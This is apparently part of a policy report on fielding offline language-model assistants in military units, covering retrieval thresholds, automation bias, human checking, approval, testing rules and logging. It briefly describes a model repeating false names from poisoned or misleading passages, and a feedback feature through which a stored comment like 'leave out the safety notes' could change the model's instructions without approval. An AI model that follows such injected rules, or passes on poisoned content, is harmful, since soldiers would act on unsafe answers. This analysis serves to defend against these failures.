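Calibration uses questions with known answers to give a raw score a definite meaning. Conformal prediction is a form of calibration that comes with a mathematical guarantee, and Feretzakis and Papaspyridis used it to choose their match threshold. They wanted to lose at most 10 percent of answerable questions. With 50 answerable calibration questions, the method works as follows:

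1. Record the best match score for each of the 50 questions.
2. Multiply the acceptable loss by one more than the number of questions: 0.1 × 51 = 5.1. Round down to 5.
3. Set the threshold at the fifth-lowest score.

If the next answerable question comes from the same source as the 50, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 51 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls below the fifth-lowest is at most 5 in 51, or 9.8 percent. This holds however the scores are distributed.

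Conformal prediction requires the new question to be interchangeable with the old ones, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that violations are "all too common". A unit breaks the condition if it calibrates on questions about trucks and then deploys with a new drone, or if it calibrates on tidy written questions and then receives hurried ones.

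The guarantee also holds only on average. When Feretzakis and Papaspyridis repeated the procedure on 2,000 random splits of their questions, the threshold kept an average of 91 percent of answerable questions, but it reached 90 percent in only 61 percent of the splits. *Filtering with Confidence* (2025) explains that the guarantee does not apply to each kind of question separately. If a fifth of a unit's questions concern diagrams, a threshold that loses 10 percent of questions overall could lose half of the diagram questions and none of the others.

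This threshold guarantees that answerable questions will reach the model, but it guarantees nothing about the answers. Other conformal methods filter an answer's claims so that a chosen share of the remaining claims are true. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested these methods by replacing true claims with plausible false ones, and the share of true claims fell below the target.

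### From Wikipedia questions to manuals

The finding most likely to carry over is that a missing topic is easier to detect than a missing fact. This follows from how matching works. Near-identical manuals may make missing facts even harder to detect, since a question about a variant missing from the library could score as high as a question whose answer is there.

The percentages are much less likely to apply elsewhere. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis used one device, one model family and seven missing articles, and the people who wrote the missing-fact questions meant them to mislead. A mechanic's questions may be easier to screen, or harder if they use slang. The researchers also did not check whether some "unanswerable" questions had answers elsewhere in the library. Wikipedia passages are mostly prose, whereas a mechanic's answer is often in a table. A unit should repeat the experiment with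 its own test questions before it sets any threshold.

### Agreement with the source

All five checks compare an answer with the library or the question, but not with the machine itself, so an answer that repeats an error in the manual can pass all five. Nearly all the false answers from the poisoned pack did so.

In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) compared how models handle missing and false evidence. Three 4-bit models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters received passages that either lacked the answer or gave a wrong name, such as a song credited to Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn. Models with an instruction to abstain answered at most 1 percent of the questions when the answer was missing, but 42 percent when the passage contained a false name. Most of the answers in the second case repeated the false name.

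Setiawan also tried asking each question again without the passages, and withholding the original answer if the model gave a different one with high confidence. That cut the 42 percent to 13 percent, but it also withheld the answers to half of the questions that the model had answered correctly from good passages. The method would probably do even worse with manuals, because it checks the document against what the model learned in training, and a small model has learned little about an army generator. An answer that passes every check can accurately be labeled "matches page 112 of the 2024 edition", but not "verified", because the device can't establish that the answer is true.

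## How people check an answer before acting on it

When an answer is labeled "matches page 112 of the 2024 edition", a person still has to check whether page 112 is about the equipment in front of them and whether the page is right. People can often do this if they have time and make the effort, but experiments show that they often accept a machine's answer without checking it.

### A check in five steps

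The procedure below is a suggestion, not an official standard.

1. Look for a source. If the device shows none, stop, and search the manual directly.
2. Open the cited page and find the figure or step on it. Read the whole procedure, because an accurate quotation can leave out the warning printed above it.
3. Compare the equipment model on the page with the data plate, and check the edition and the date of the library.
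4. Compare the answer with something that does not depend on that page, such as a marking on the part, a gauge reading or what an experienced mechanic knows.
5. If anything disagrees, stop and ask a supervisor, or the remote expert if there is a link.

A reader can catch a misquotation by opening the cited page, and can catch a correct figure for the wrong machine by checking the data plate. An error in the manual itself can be caught only with an independent source. A paper copy of the same edition isn't independent, because it has the same misprint. A second person rereading the page isn't independent either, but may notice a line that the first reader missed.

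The procedure starts from what the device displays, so it can miss what the device omits. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, warns that when a tool reports no problem, reviewers treat that as evidence that nothing is wrong. A technician should therefore read the warnings on the page even if the answer mentions none.

### Ten minutes and thirty seconds

Suppose a generator starts and then stops after a minute, and the technician has ten minutes to fix it or send for another. The assistant suggests a clogged fuel filter and cites a page of the manual. Asking the question takes about a minute, and reading the page and checking the data plate take perhaps four. The technician can spend two more inspecting the filter, which provides evidence independent of the manual. That leaves three minutes to consult a colleague or call for another generator.

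A medic with 30 seconds may not get an answer in time, because Field Care GPT, the offline medical assistant, took 48 seconds on average. A short answer on a MacBook Air would take an estimated 17 seconds, leaving the medic 13 seconds to open a page, read it and compare it with the patient. Plain search took about a second per question in the truck-manual study. The medic can use it to bring up a treatment card that the unit's medical staff approved before the mission, so most of the checking is already done.

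| Time available | Checks that fit | Uses the limit rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | All five steps, for one fault and a few pages | Work that depends on a document or specialist the crew can't reach |
| Two minutes | Source, page, edition and equipment model | Unfamiliar procedures, and work that is hard to undo |
| Thirty seconds | Reading one approved card | Any generated answer about a dose or the order of treatment |

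How long someone has to check an answer depends more on the situation than on the job. A medic on the second day of caring for a stable patient may have ten minutes, while a mechanic under fire may have thirty seconds.

### Patriot and Aegis

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, leads people to follow bad advice or miss problems the machine didn't flag. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compare two American air-defense systems with similar automation but very different rules for their crews.

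The Army's guidance for its Patriot missile batteries made automatic engagement the default, because crews have very little time to decide whether to engage a ballistic missile. Training emphasized drills over judgment, and the system's success in the 1991 Gulf War encouraged crews to trust it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which killed a total of three people. In some of these incidents, the system was in a semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the decision to engage a target that the system had misidentified.

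The Navy trained its Aegis crews to rely on their own judgment and warned them that parts of the system could fail. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified the plane as civilian and climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported it as military and descending.

Patriot and Aegis control weapons, and each accident had several causes, so these cases can't show how often a mechanic will defer to a language model. But the Patriot incidents show that requiring a person's approval does not ensure that the person checks anything. The Vincennes case shows that people can also make mistakes by disregarding correct information from a machine.

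### Identifying aircraft with an AI's advice

Experiments can measure how often advice changes people's minds. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) showed each of 9,000 adults in nine countries ten pictures of aircraft. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

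People with the least background in AI switched their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent among people with somewhat more background and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that people who know a little about AI become overconfident about it, and that they learn its limits as they come to know more.

The switching rate includes people who followed good advice, so not every switch was a mistake. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, hardly better than guessing, so many had little reason to prefer their own answers, unlike a mechanic who knows the vehicle.

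In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. On the easier pictures, where participants could check the advice by eye, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 percent, counting trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimates are 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the comparison group, after adjusting for age, practice scores and other differences.

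The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. This figure probably overstates the problem, because it seems to include people who already had the right answer and had nothing to change. If every easy picture with AI advice counted as a trial, the cadets would have had about 236 × 5 × 4/9 = 524 trials, which is close to the 516 the paper reports.

Military education may explain why the cadets did better than the public, but the study can't establish that because the cadets also knew more about AI, included more men and took part three years later. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested as when they described it as still in testing, while the public barely distinguished between the two. A unit can control what it tells soldiers about testing, so this finding is a reason to tell them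 how their assistant scored in each subject.

### What explanations and citations do

Experiments on how well soldiers catch a language model's mistakes are hard to find, so the closest evidence comes from civilians. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults hard factual questions and replies from a fictional model that was right half the time. The replies came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

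| Theta's reply | Final answers correct when Theta was right | Final answers correct when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| With both | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the language model Theta, whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped in both cases, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, sources also raised people's confidence from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale, even though most of their final answers were wrong.

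When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one source still answered correctly only 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had sources but did not open them. Careful people may be more likely to open sources, so opening them may not explain the whole difference. The questions were also deliberately difficult, and the wrong answers often sounded more plausible than the right ones. Tasks in which someone opened a source took 2.11 minutes on average, about a minute longer than the others.

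Theta's sources were web pages that a reader had to search through, but a maintenance tool can open the manual at the cited line. This should help because people check less when checking takes more effort. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI-suggested labels and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort.

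Some users cannot check an answer, such as a soldier whose device doesn't display the page. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) simulated this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* by giving high-school graduates university entrance problems that were too hard for them to solve. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. The published scores imply that participants rejected 47 percent of the wrong answers when they saw only the answer, 42 percent when they also saw an argument for it, and 53 percent when they saw arguments for and against it.

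Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The evidence for that is weak. Each version had 25 participants and about 200 judgments, so a difference of 10 percentage points could be due to chance. People who saw the model's full reasoning judged 60.4 percent of answers correctly, the same share as people who saw both arguments. Even if the effect is real, a small model would need extra time and battery power to write the second argument. Displaying the manual page takes less of both and gives the reader evidence that the model did not write.

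Technicians can also name the likely fault, or estimate the torque, before reading the AI's reply. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which people relied less on bad advice if they had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. A mechanic who expects about 50 foot-pounds will question a reply of 500, but probably not one of 54.

### How many mistakes a reviewer catches

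Even experts vary widely in how often they catch a wrong suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category 82.3 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent.

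Clinicians did better in a study cited in *Black Box Warning*, where they accepted wrong automated readings of heart traces in a quarter of cases. The tasks are too different to average the results, but the results make it hard to assume that a reviewer will catch nearly every error.

In an invented example, an assistant gives 1,000 answers and 50 of them (5 percent) are wrong. If reviewers catch 30 percent of the mistakes, soldiers act on 35 wrong answers. If reviewers catch 60 percent, soldiers act on 20, and if they catch 90 percent, soldiers act on 5.

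Suppose the device's own checks catch 60 percent of the mistakes before anyone sees them, and reviewers also catch 60 percent. If the two checks fail independently, soldiers act on 50 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 8 wrong answers. But if 10 of the 50 wrong answers faithfully repeat an error in the manual, all 10 get through, because the device and the reviewer both check them against the same faulty page. Of the other 40, 40 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4 get through, so soldiers act on about 16 wrong answers instead of 8.

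| Reviewers catch | Wrong answers acted on, with review only | With device checks too, if failures are independent | With device checks too, if 10 errors are in the manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35 | 14 | 21 |
| 60% | 20 | 8 | 16 |
| 90% | 5 | 2 | 12 |

With excellent reviewers, 10 of the 12 remaining mistakes come from the manual, so reading the page more carefully would barely help. Checking an independent source would help, so the fourth step of the procedure is worth the time it takes.

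The two checks can also miss the same mistakes when the manual is correct. Software catches easy mistakes, such as an invented page number, but misses ones that look right, such as a real figure for a similar generator, which are also harder for people to catch. A unit should therefore test its reviewers on wrong answers that have already passed the device's checks, and also count the correct answers they reject. If reviewers reject 5 percent of the 950 correct answers, crews have to make about 48 unnecessary searches.

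Improving the model may make reviewers less alert. The West Point paper cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose a better model makes 20 mistakes instead of 50, but its users relax and catch 30 percent of them instead of 60. They then act on 14 wrong answers instead of 20, a drop of only 30 percent even though the model makes 60 percent fewer mistakes.

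### What the Brazilian pilot measured

The Brazilian Air Force's pilot study of September 2026 tested people and a model separately. Dantas and colleagues recruited two officers and two enlisted analysts, each with at least four years' experience analyzing images. On the ten-question test described earlier, the analysts averaged 9.5 in 26.5 minutes, and the offline model scored 8 in 7.1 minutes but didn't justify its answers.

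No analyst saw the model's answers, so the pilot doesn't show how well an analyst would do with the model's help. If the analysts had accepted every answer, their average would have fallen from 9.5 to 8. If they had corrected both mistakes and kept the eight correct answers, they would have scored 10, but checking would have taken some of the 19 minutes saved.

In one medical trial, a language model's score when working alone poorly predicted how well physicians did with its help. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with the model and some without. Those with the model scored 76 percent and the others 74 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it, but access to it did little for physicians who didn't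 know when to believe its answers.

In the second part of the Brazilian pilot, the analysts wrote a reconnaissance report by hand and rated the work on a seven-point scale. They gave it 6.0 for mental demand, 5.0 for effort and 4.2 for overall workload. The ratings suggest that the analysts could use some help, but they are not evidence that this system would provide it.

In the planned follow-up, the same analysts will write a report with the assistant. Dantas and colleagues will measure workload again and ask about usability, trust and willingness to use the tool. Everyone will have done the task by hand first, so practice alone could make the second attempt easier. The planned questionnaires don't measure how many of the assistant's mistakes analysts accept. The team could measure this by planting a few wrong answers among the assistant's replies.

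When a user of the Brazilian system clicks thumbs-down and adds a comment, the software stores the comment as a rule and inserts it into the model's instructions for later questions. It can hold up to 15 rules. During development, a reviewer asked for target descriptions in numbered lists to make them faster to read, and the model was using the lists within two turns.

That request was harmless, but the same mechanism would accept "leave out the safety notes, we know them". The paper describes no approval step. A mistaken comment about doctrine could also shape later answers, and an analyst reading those answers might not know that the comment existed. Each new rule changes the system that the testers approved, so the software should hold comments until a responsible person has read them and rerun the test questions.

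### Practice with wrong answers

There is still little evidence that training improves checking. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that doctors may benefit more from language models if they are also trained in how AI works. Professional experience also seems to help. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical professionals with more experience relied less on an AI's estimates of tissue samples, but the paper warns that they may also ignore good advice.

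The radiologists' experiment suggests that training should avoid starting with a run of correct answers. Its ten correct suggestions in a row were meant to establish the product's credibility, much as a vendor's demonstration is. A unit could instead mix wrong answers into its first training session, such as a figure for a similar machine, an outdated value, or a procedure with its warning left out. The instructor would record how many each soldier caught. Some correct answers should look odd, so that soldiers learn to check answers instead of rejecting whatever seems unfamiliar.

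*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) found that five answers with misleading confidence ratings were enough to have a lasting effect on people's trust. A short training exercise is therefore worthwhile, but a clumsy one could put soldiers off a useful tool. Training should end by showing soldiers the device's actual error rates on the subjects they will ask about.

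### From a strong model to a weaker one

Soldiers may learn to trust an assistant that runs on a leading commercial model at their base, and then use a much smaller model in the field. No published experiment seems to have followed people through that change, so any claim about whether their trust would carry over is an inference from related research.

The closest evidence is a study of drivers, cited in the brief by Kahn and colleagues on automation bias. Drivers who first used more capable automation used that experience as their baseline for trusting other systems. According to research cited in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), users of AI that does many jobs base their expectations on early experience and revise them slowly. *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018) found that how much trust in a robot carried over from one task to another depended partly on how similar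 the tasks seemed.

Two chat windows with the same name and layout seem very similar, so users would probably carry some trust over from one to the other. The change could also come at a bad moment, because under the original cloud-based design for special operations troops in the Pacific, soldiers would build their habits on the larger model in peacetime and depend on the smaller one when they were busiest.

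*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that people under time pressure were worse at telling when to use an AI's advice. High stakes may not make people more skeptical. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people took longer over decisions when more depended on them but tended to accept wrong advice more often, although the latter result was only a trend.

The small local model's slower replies might alert users that something has changed, but they don't show which answers are wrong. A different name and screen color would make the change of model clearer. Soldiers should also train on the local model with the network off, so that they judge it by its own mistakes rather than the larger model's successes.

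### When there is no time to check

Some commanders will object that review is too slow for combat. Col. Patrick Sullivan writes in the Modern War Institute's *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (2026) that AI is already "compressing decision cycles". An enemy who acts at once on a machine's output could move before a unit finishes checking. Delay can also get soldiers killed, for example when a broken vehicle is within range of artillery. Some headquarters are already deciding where they can remove review. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, says in Ceder (2026), *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, that his staff consider "daily and weekly" which tasks AI agents could do on their own.

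The objection is sound for some tasks. If 95 percent of a tool's answers are right, using them unchecked makes sense as long as a wrong answer does less than 19 times as much harm as withholding a right one. Restarting a radio easily meets that condition, because the crew will know within a minute whether it worked and a failed attempt does little harm.

The case for acting quickly is much weaker where a mistake is hard to reverse, and Sullivan's own introduction warns that "Speed absent judgment creates strategic risk." Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that in the first 30 days of the 2003 war, Patriot batteries faced nine ballistic missile attacks they might have been expected to counter, while aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Rules that suited fast missiles were dangerous to the many friendly aircraft. Brookings judges that automation and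 its speed were probably enough on their own to cause the shootdown of an allied Tornado jet.

Checking a local language model's answer often takes less time than waiting for it. On a laptop, an answer late in a long conversation can take more than two minutes, and opening its source added about one minute in the experiment with Theta. A soldier who can't spare that minute probably can't wait for the model either. For emergencies it expects, the unit can approve cards beforehand and load them where a search will find them in a second. In an emergency that nobody foresaw, an unchecked suggestion may still be better than nothing if the crew can try it safely, such as swapping a radio battery, but they should not set a fuel pressure that way.

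## Approving the tool, keeping records and withdrawing it

Before anyone is in a hurry, a unit should decide which of the tool's answers its soldiers may act on. In the US armed forces this takes three steps, usually carried out by different people. A security official grants an authority to operate (ATO), formally accepting the risk of running certain software on a certain system. Testers measure how often the tool is wrong. A commander then permits particular people to use it for particular tasks.

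| Decision | Question it answers | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to operate | Could the software expose data or let an attacker in? | Security tests, settings, list of components | Whether the answers are right |
| Performance testing | How often is the tool wrong, and on which subjects? | Results from the actual device | Whether those errors are acceptable for a given job |
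| Commander's permission | May these soldiers use it for this task? | Security and test results, plus the unit's training | Faults that nobody tested for |

The Air Force lawyer DeLaCerda explains in *Large Language Models* that military staff may enter controlled information (sensitive but not secret) only into approved systems, and that other restrictions can rule out a use even when the tool has security approval. In 2023 the Navy issued guidance that recommended against any operational use of commercial language models, even with no controlled information involved.

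Courtney (2026) reports in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that a tool with security approval (an ATO) for the Army's enterprise network needs a separate assessment for disconnected devices in the field. If the Army copied AIAM, its maintenance assistant, to a laptop, the laptop version would probably need its own ATO.

### The approval file

The evidence for all three decisions belongs in one file. Courtney describes the "assurance case", a structured argument, backed by test evidence, that a system is trustworthy enough for a specific range of uses. The file below applies that idea to an invented offline assistant for generators.

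| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Permitted tasks | Finding procedures, specifications and likely faults for two named generators |
| Forbidden tasks | Setting fuel pressure without a second source; anything about explosives, medicine or targets |
| Users | Mechanics who have practiced spotting wrong answers |
| Model | Name, base model, hash of the 4-bit file, reasoning setting, standing instructions |
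| Library | Pack 14, with the edition and date of each manual |
| Device | Laptop type, operating system, ATO number |
| Test results | 6 wrong answers to 300 questions, none dangerous; search alone failed on 15 |
| Known failures | Often misses diagrams; sometimes answers for the wrong generator |
| Expiry | 90 days after signature |
| Names | Who accepted the test results, who permitted the use, whom to call about a fault |

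Six errors in 300 questions is a rate of 2 percent, but the true rate could be nearly 4 percent, so the file should give both figures. Few soldiers will read the whole file, so the permitted tasks, forbidden tasks and known failures should fit on a card inside the laptop's lid.

Other units could use the file too, but little in the current system encourages sharing. Defense officials told GAO that department policy did not require them to collect lessons learned from buying AI. Courtney notes that one service's certification of a model carries no formal weight with another service's testers. A Marine unit that adopts an Army tool may have to rediscover the same failures.

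### American rules on testing generative AI

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) is the most detailed American text on operational testing of AI, but it excludes generative AI, including language models, until test procedures for it mature. It still tells testers to plan for hallucinations, which are mainly a problem of generative models.

A program office can still borrow from the manual. The manual requires a set of test data that developers never see and an assessment of how compression affects a model. Program managers must define which changes after fielding will trigger new tests. Testers must also support ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode if the system performs badly.

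Other documents fill part of the gap. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) offers advice on testing during development, and CDAO's generative AI toolkit, described earlier, offers more. The rules on security seem firmer. Jamison (2026) reports in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* that a new manual sets policy and procedures for cyber testing across all the department's systems. None of these documents appears to set a limit on how many wrong torque values a tool may give.

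According to Courtney, Congress used the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 to require the Pentagon to set up a team by June 2026 to write a framework with performance standards and testing procedures for AI models. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, gave defense and intelligence officials until October 3 to submit standard test methods for review. Some of those methods may be classified, which would make them less useful to a small program or an outside tester.

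### Directive 3000.09 and advisory tools

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's best-known rule on autonomy, is about weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. People who authorize or operate either kind must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023).

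An assistant that looks up an oil capacity is not a weapon system, so the directive doesn't cover it. A program that ranks targets for an officer is harder to classify, because the directive covers such functions when they are part of a weapon system, but the program may be separate software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for updating the definition so that software that selects targets and decides when to strike counts as a weapon system in its own right.

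The directive's text dates from January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). NSPM-11 gave the Secretary 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to update it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in the summer, so a program office should check which text is in force.

Congress may also regulate planning tools directly. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Senate's defense bill, as it stood in June 2026, would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill did not explain what that judgment would involve, and the Patriot incidents showed that a person can approve a machine's output without judging it.

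### Britain, NATO and the European Union

Britain's rules are broader. JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI from November 2024, covers AI across defense, so it can apply to an advisory tool that isn't part of a weapon. It requires defense organizations to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, so a unit with doubts about a tool has someone to ask.

NATO's members have agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. For an offline assistant, traceability requires records of what the tool did, and governability includes the ability to switch it off when it behaves in unintended ways. The principles set no error limits, so each country has to choose its own.

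The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, but it could apply if a civilian repair company used the same maintenance assistant. The Act can also help military buyers indirectly, because companies that offer general-purpose models on the European market must publish a summary of the content used to train them.

### When advice engages the law of armed conflict

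The law of armed conflict matters when a tool's advice feeds into a decision it governs, such as what to attack, how to protect civilians, or how to treat prisoners and the wounded. Most answers from a maintenance assistant have no bearing on such decisions. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its targets are not civilian. The United States has not joined the Protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

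Suppose an offline model summarizes 40 pages of reports about a village and omits the sentence saying that a warehouse now serves as a clinic. A commander who orders a strike after reading the summary still made that decision. Whether the commander broke the law depends largely on what checks were feasible with the time and information available. Relying on the summary alone would be hard to defend if the approval file warned that the model's summaries omit details and the staff had an hour to read the reports. It would be easier to defend if the commander had two minutes to stop an attack and no other source.

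Other people may share responsibility. The state answers to other states for violations by its armed forces, whatever software they used. NSPM-11 holds commanders at every level accountable, but that passage concerns civil liberties, surveillance and ideological bias, not wrong answers in general. Ordinary military duties cover other wrong answers. If a mechanic follows the approved procedure and damages an engine because of a misprint, investigators should look first at the people who checked and signed the library. If a commander let mechanics use the tool for a forbidden task, the commander should bear more of the responsibility.

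A contract doesn't settle these questions either. In its AI strategy of January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, ordered that its AI contracts include "any lawful use" language. Defense One (2026) takes this to mean that a use of AI need only meet the department's legal standard for force in general, not a stricter one for AI. The language limits what a vendor can forbid, but it doesn't show that a model is good enough for a task.

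### New models within 30 days

The Pentagon's 30-day aim comes from the same strategy, which directs CDAO to arrange deliveries with vendors so that the department can deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. The strategy makes this "a primary procurement criterion". The target applies to supplying models and does not require every unit to install each one. But the strategy also lists ATOs and testing among the "blockers" to eliminate, and creates a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by law.

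*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says that NSPM-11 also mandates deployment within a month. The memorandum's public text contains no such deadline, although it calls for the most advanced models "without delay". The paper says, too, that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance. This is only partly fair, because the memorandum assigns test methods and a joint assurance strategy to named officials, including the director of the National Security Agency.

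The strategy argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." U.S. Pacific Command's *AFCEA Event Highlights Mission-Ready AI and PMTEC’s Role in Pacific Warfighting Readiness* (2026) reports a more practical argument from Andre Stridiron, who manages a training and experimentation program. He says that products developed years earlier no longer suit a region where threats change daily, and he invites companies to test prototypes beside operators during exercises. Such tests can reveal problems that laboratory tests would miss. Waiting also means that soldiers keep using an older model that may make more mistakes.

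Kane and Chaudhry agree that the Pentagon needed to remove old barriers, but they argue that squeezing evaluation into 30 days defeats its purpose. If nobody has mapped how a model fails, operators learn not to trust it and stop using it. The evidence on automation bias suggests the opposite danger, that operators will trust the model too much, and in either case they need to know where it fails.

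Thirty days is probably enough to retest a familiar tool, but not to test a new one. The question sets in the test plan described earlier require about 1,250 answers (300 + 800 + 100 + 50), which a laptop can produce in six hours at 17 seconds each. Software can compare the 800 consistency answers, and an expert can review the other 450 in about a week at five minutes each. This schedule assumes that the questions already exist and that the model passes the first time. Writing new questions after a failure could easily use up the rest of the month.

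Security approval takes longer still. Courtney reports that an authority to operate (ATO) routinely takes three to six months or more in all three services he examined. Delivery to a disconnected unit adds further delay because a whole model is usually too large to send by radio. Such a unit can skip most releases and update when a new model does clearly better on the unit's own questions.

### Cuts to the testing office

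The Pentagon's independent testing office has shrunk while pressure for speed has grown. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which Congress created in 1983, oversees realistic tests of major weapons. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) ordered cuts, citing an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential functions. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports a new staff limit of 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader.

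The office lost most of its civilian posts and then regained some, though sources differ on how many it had before the cut. A table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists civilian posts that add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives a starting figure of 126 posts, 106 of them filled. The table may leave out some categories.

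The number of programs on DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Remaining staff told GAO that they had to take on more programs, some in fields they didn't know, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortcomings. A letter from lawmakers, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), says that all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by July 31, 2026.

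A small maintenance assistant is unlikely to be on that list, so the cuts may not affect its tests directly. But DOT&E also wrote Manual 5000.101, and it now has fewer people to extend the manual to generative AI. CDAO's office for responsible AI is also short of staff, and had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). The services and agencies carry out most responsible-AI work themselves, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026. The people who test a small tool may therefore work for the organization that wants to field it, which is another reason to set the error limits in advance.

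### What a disconnected device records

Once the tool is in the field, the device has to keep its own records, because no central server sees what it does. Each log entry should contain:

- the time, and the versions of the model, library and settings
- the question, the retrieved passages and the answer
- the result of each automatic check
- whether the soldier opened the source or reported a problem

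If the log stores passages as reference numbers, an entry might take 2 kilobytes. At 50 questions a day, a month's log comes to about 3 megabytes, which takes just over six minutes to send at 64 kilobits per second.

Encryption can limit what an enemy learns from a captured log. The device encrypts each finished entry with a public key, while the private key needed to read it stays at base. The device can still add to the log, but neither the crew nor anyone who seizes the device can read earlier entries. The software may therefore need to keep the last day or two readable for the crew.

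Each log entry can include a hash of the previous entry to expose tampering. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. A person with full control of the device could still rebuild the whole chain or delete the newest entries. The unit can guard against this by regularly sending the latest hash to headquarters. A hash is typically 32 bytes, short enough to send over a slow radio link.

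Merging logs after reconnection is easy if devices only add entries, because the server can sort the entries by device number and entry number without conflicts. Shared records, such as the status of a vehicle, are harder to merge. Killcommons's *Edge-Enabled Multimodal Clinical Workflows Under DIL Operational Constraints* describes a vendor's medical system that queues changes while offline and resolves conflicts by fixed rules when it reconnects. The vendor plans to measure how much work people still have to do by hand, but has published no results.

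A fixed rule for choosing between conflicting entries can make the same mistake every time. Suppose the rule keeps the newest entry, and one laptop's clock is an hour fast. A crew marks a vehicle "ready" on that laptop at 10:00, and another crew marks it "unsafe" on a different laptop at 10:30. The "ready" entry is stamped 11:00, so the server keeps it. For anything that affects safety, the software should keep both entries and flag them for a supervisor to resolve.

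### Reporting a fault and recalling a version

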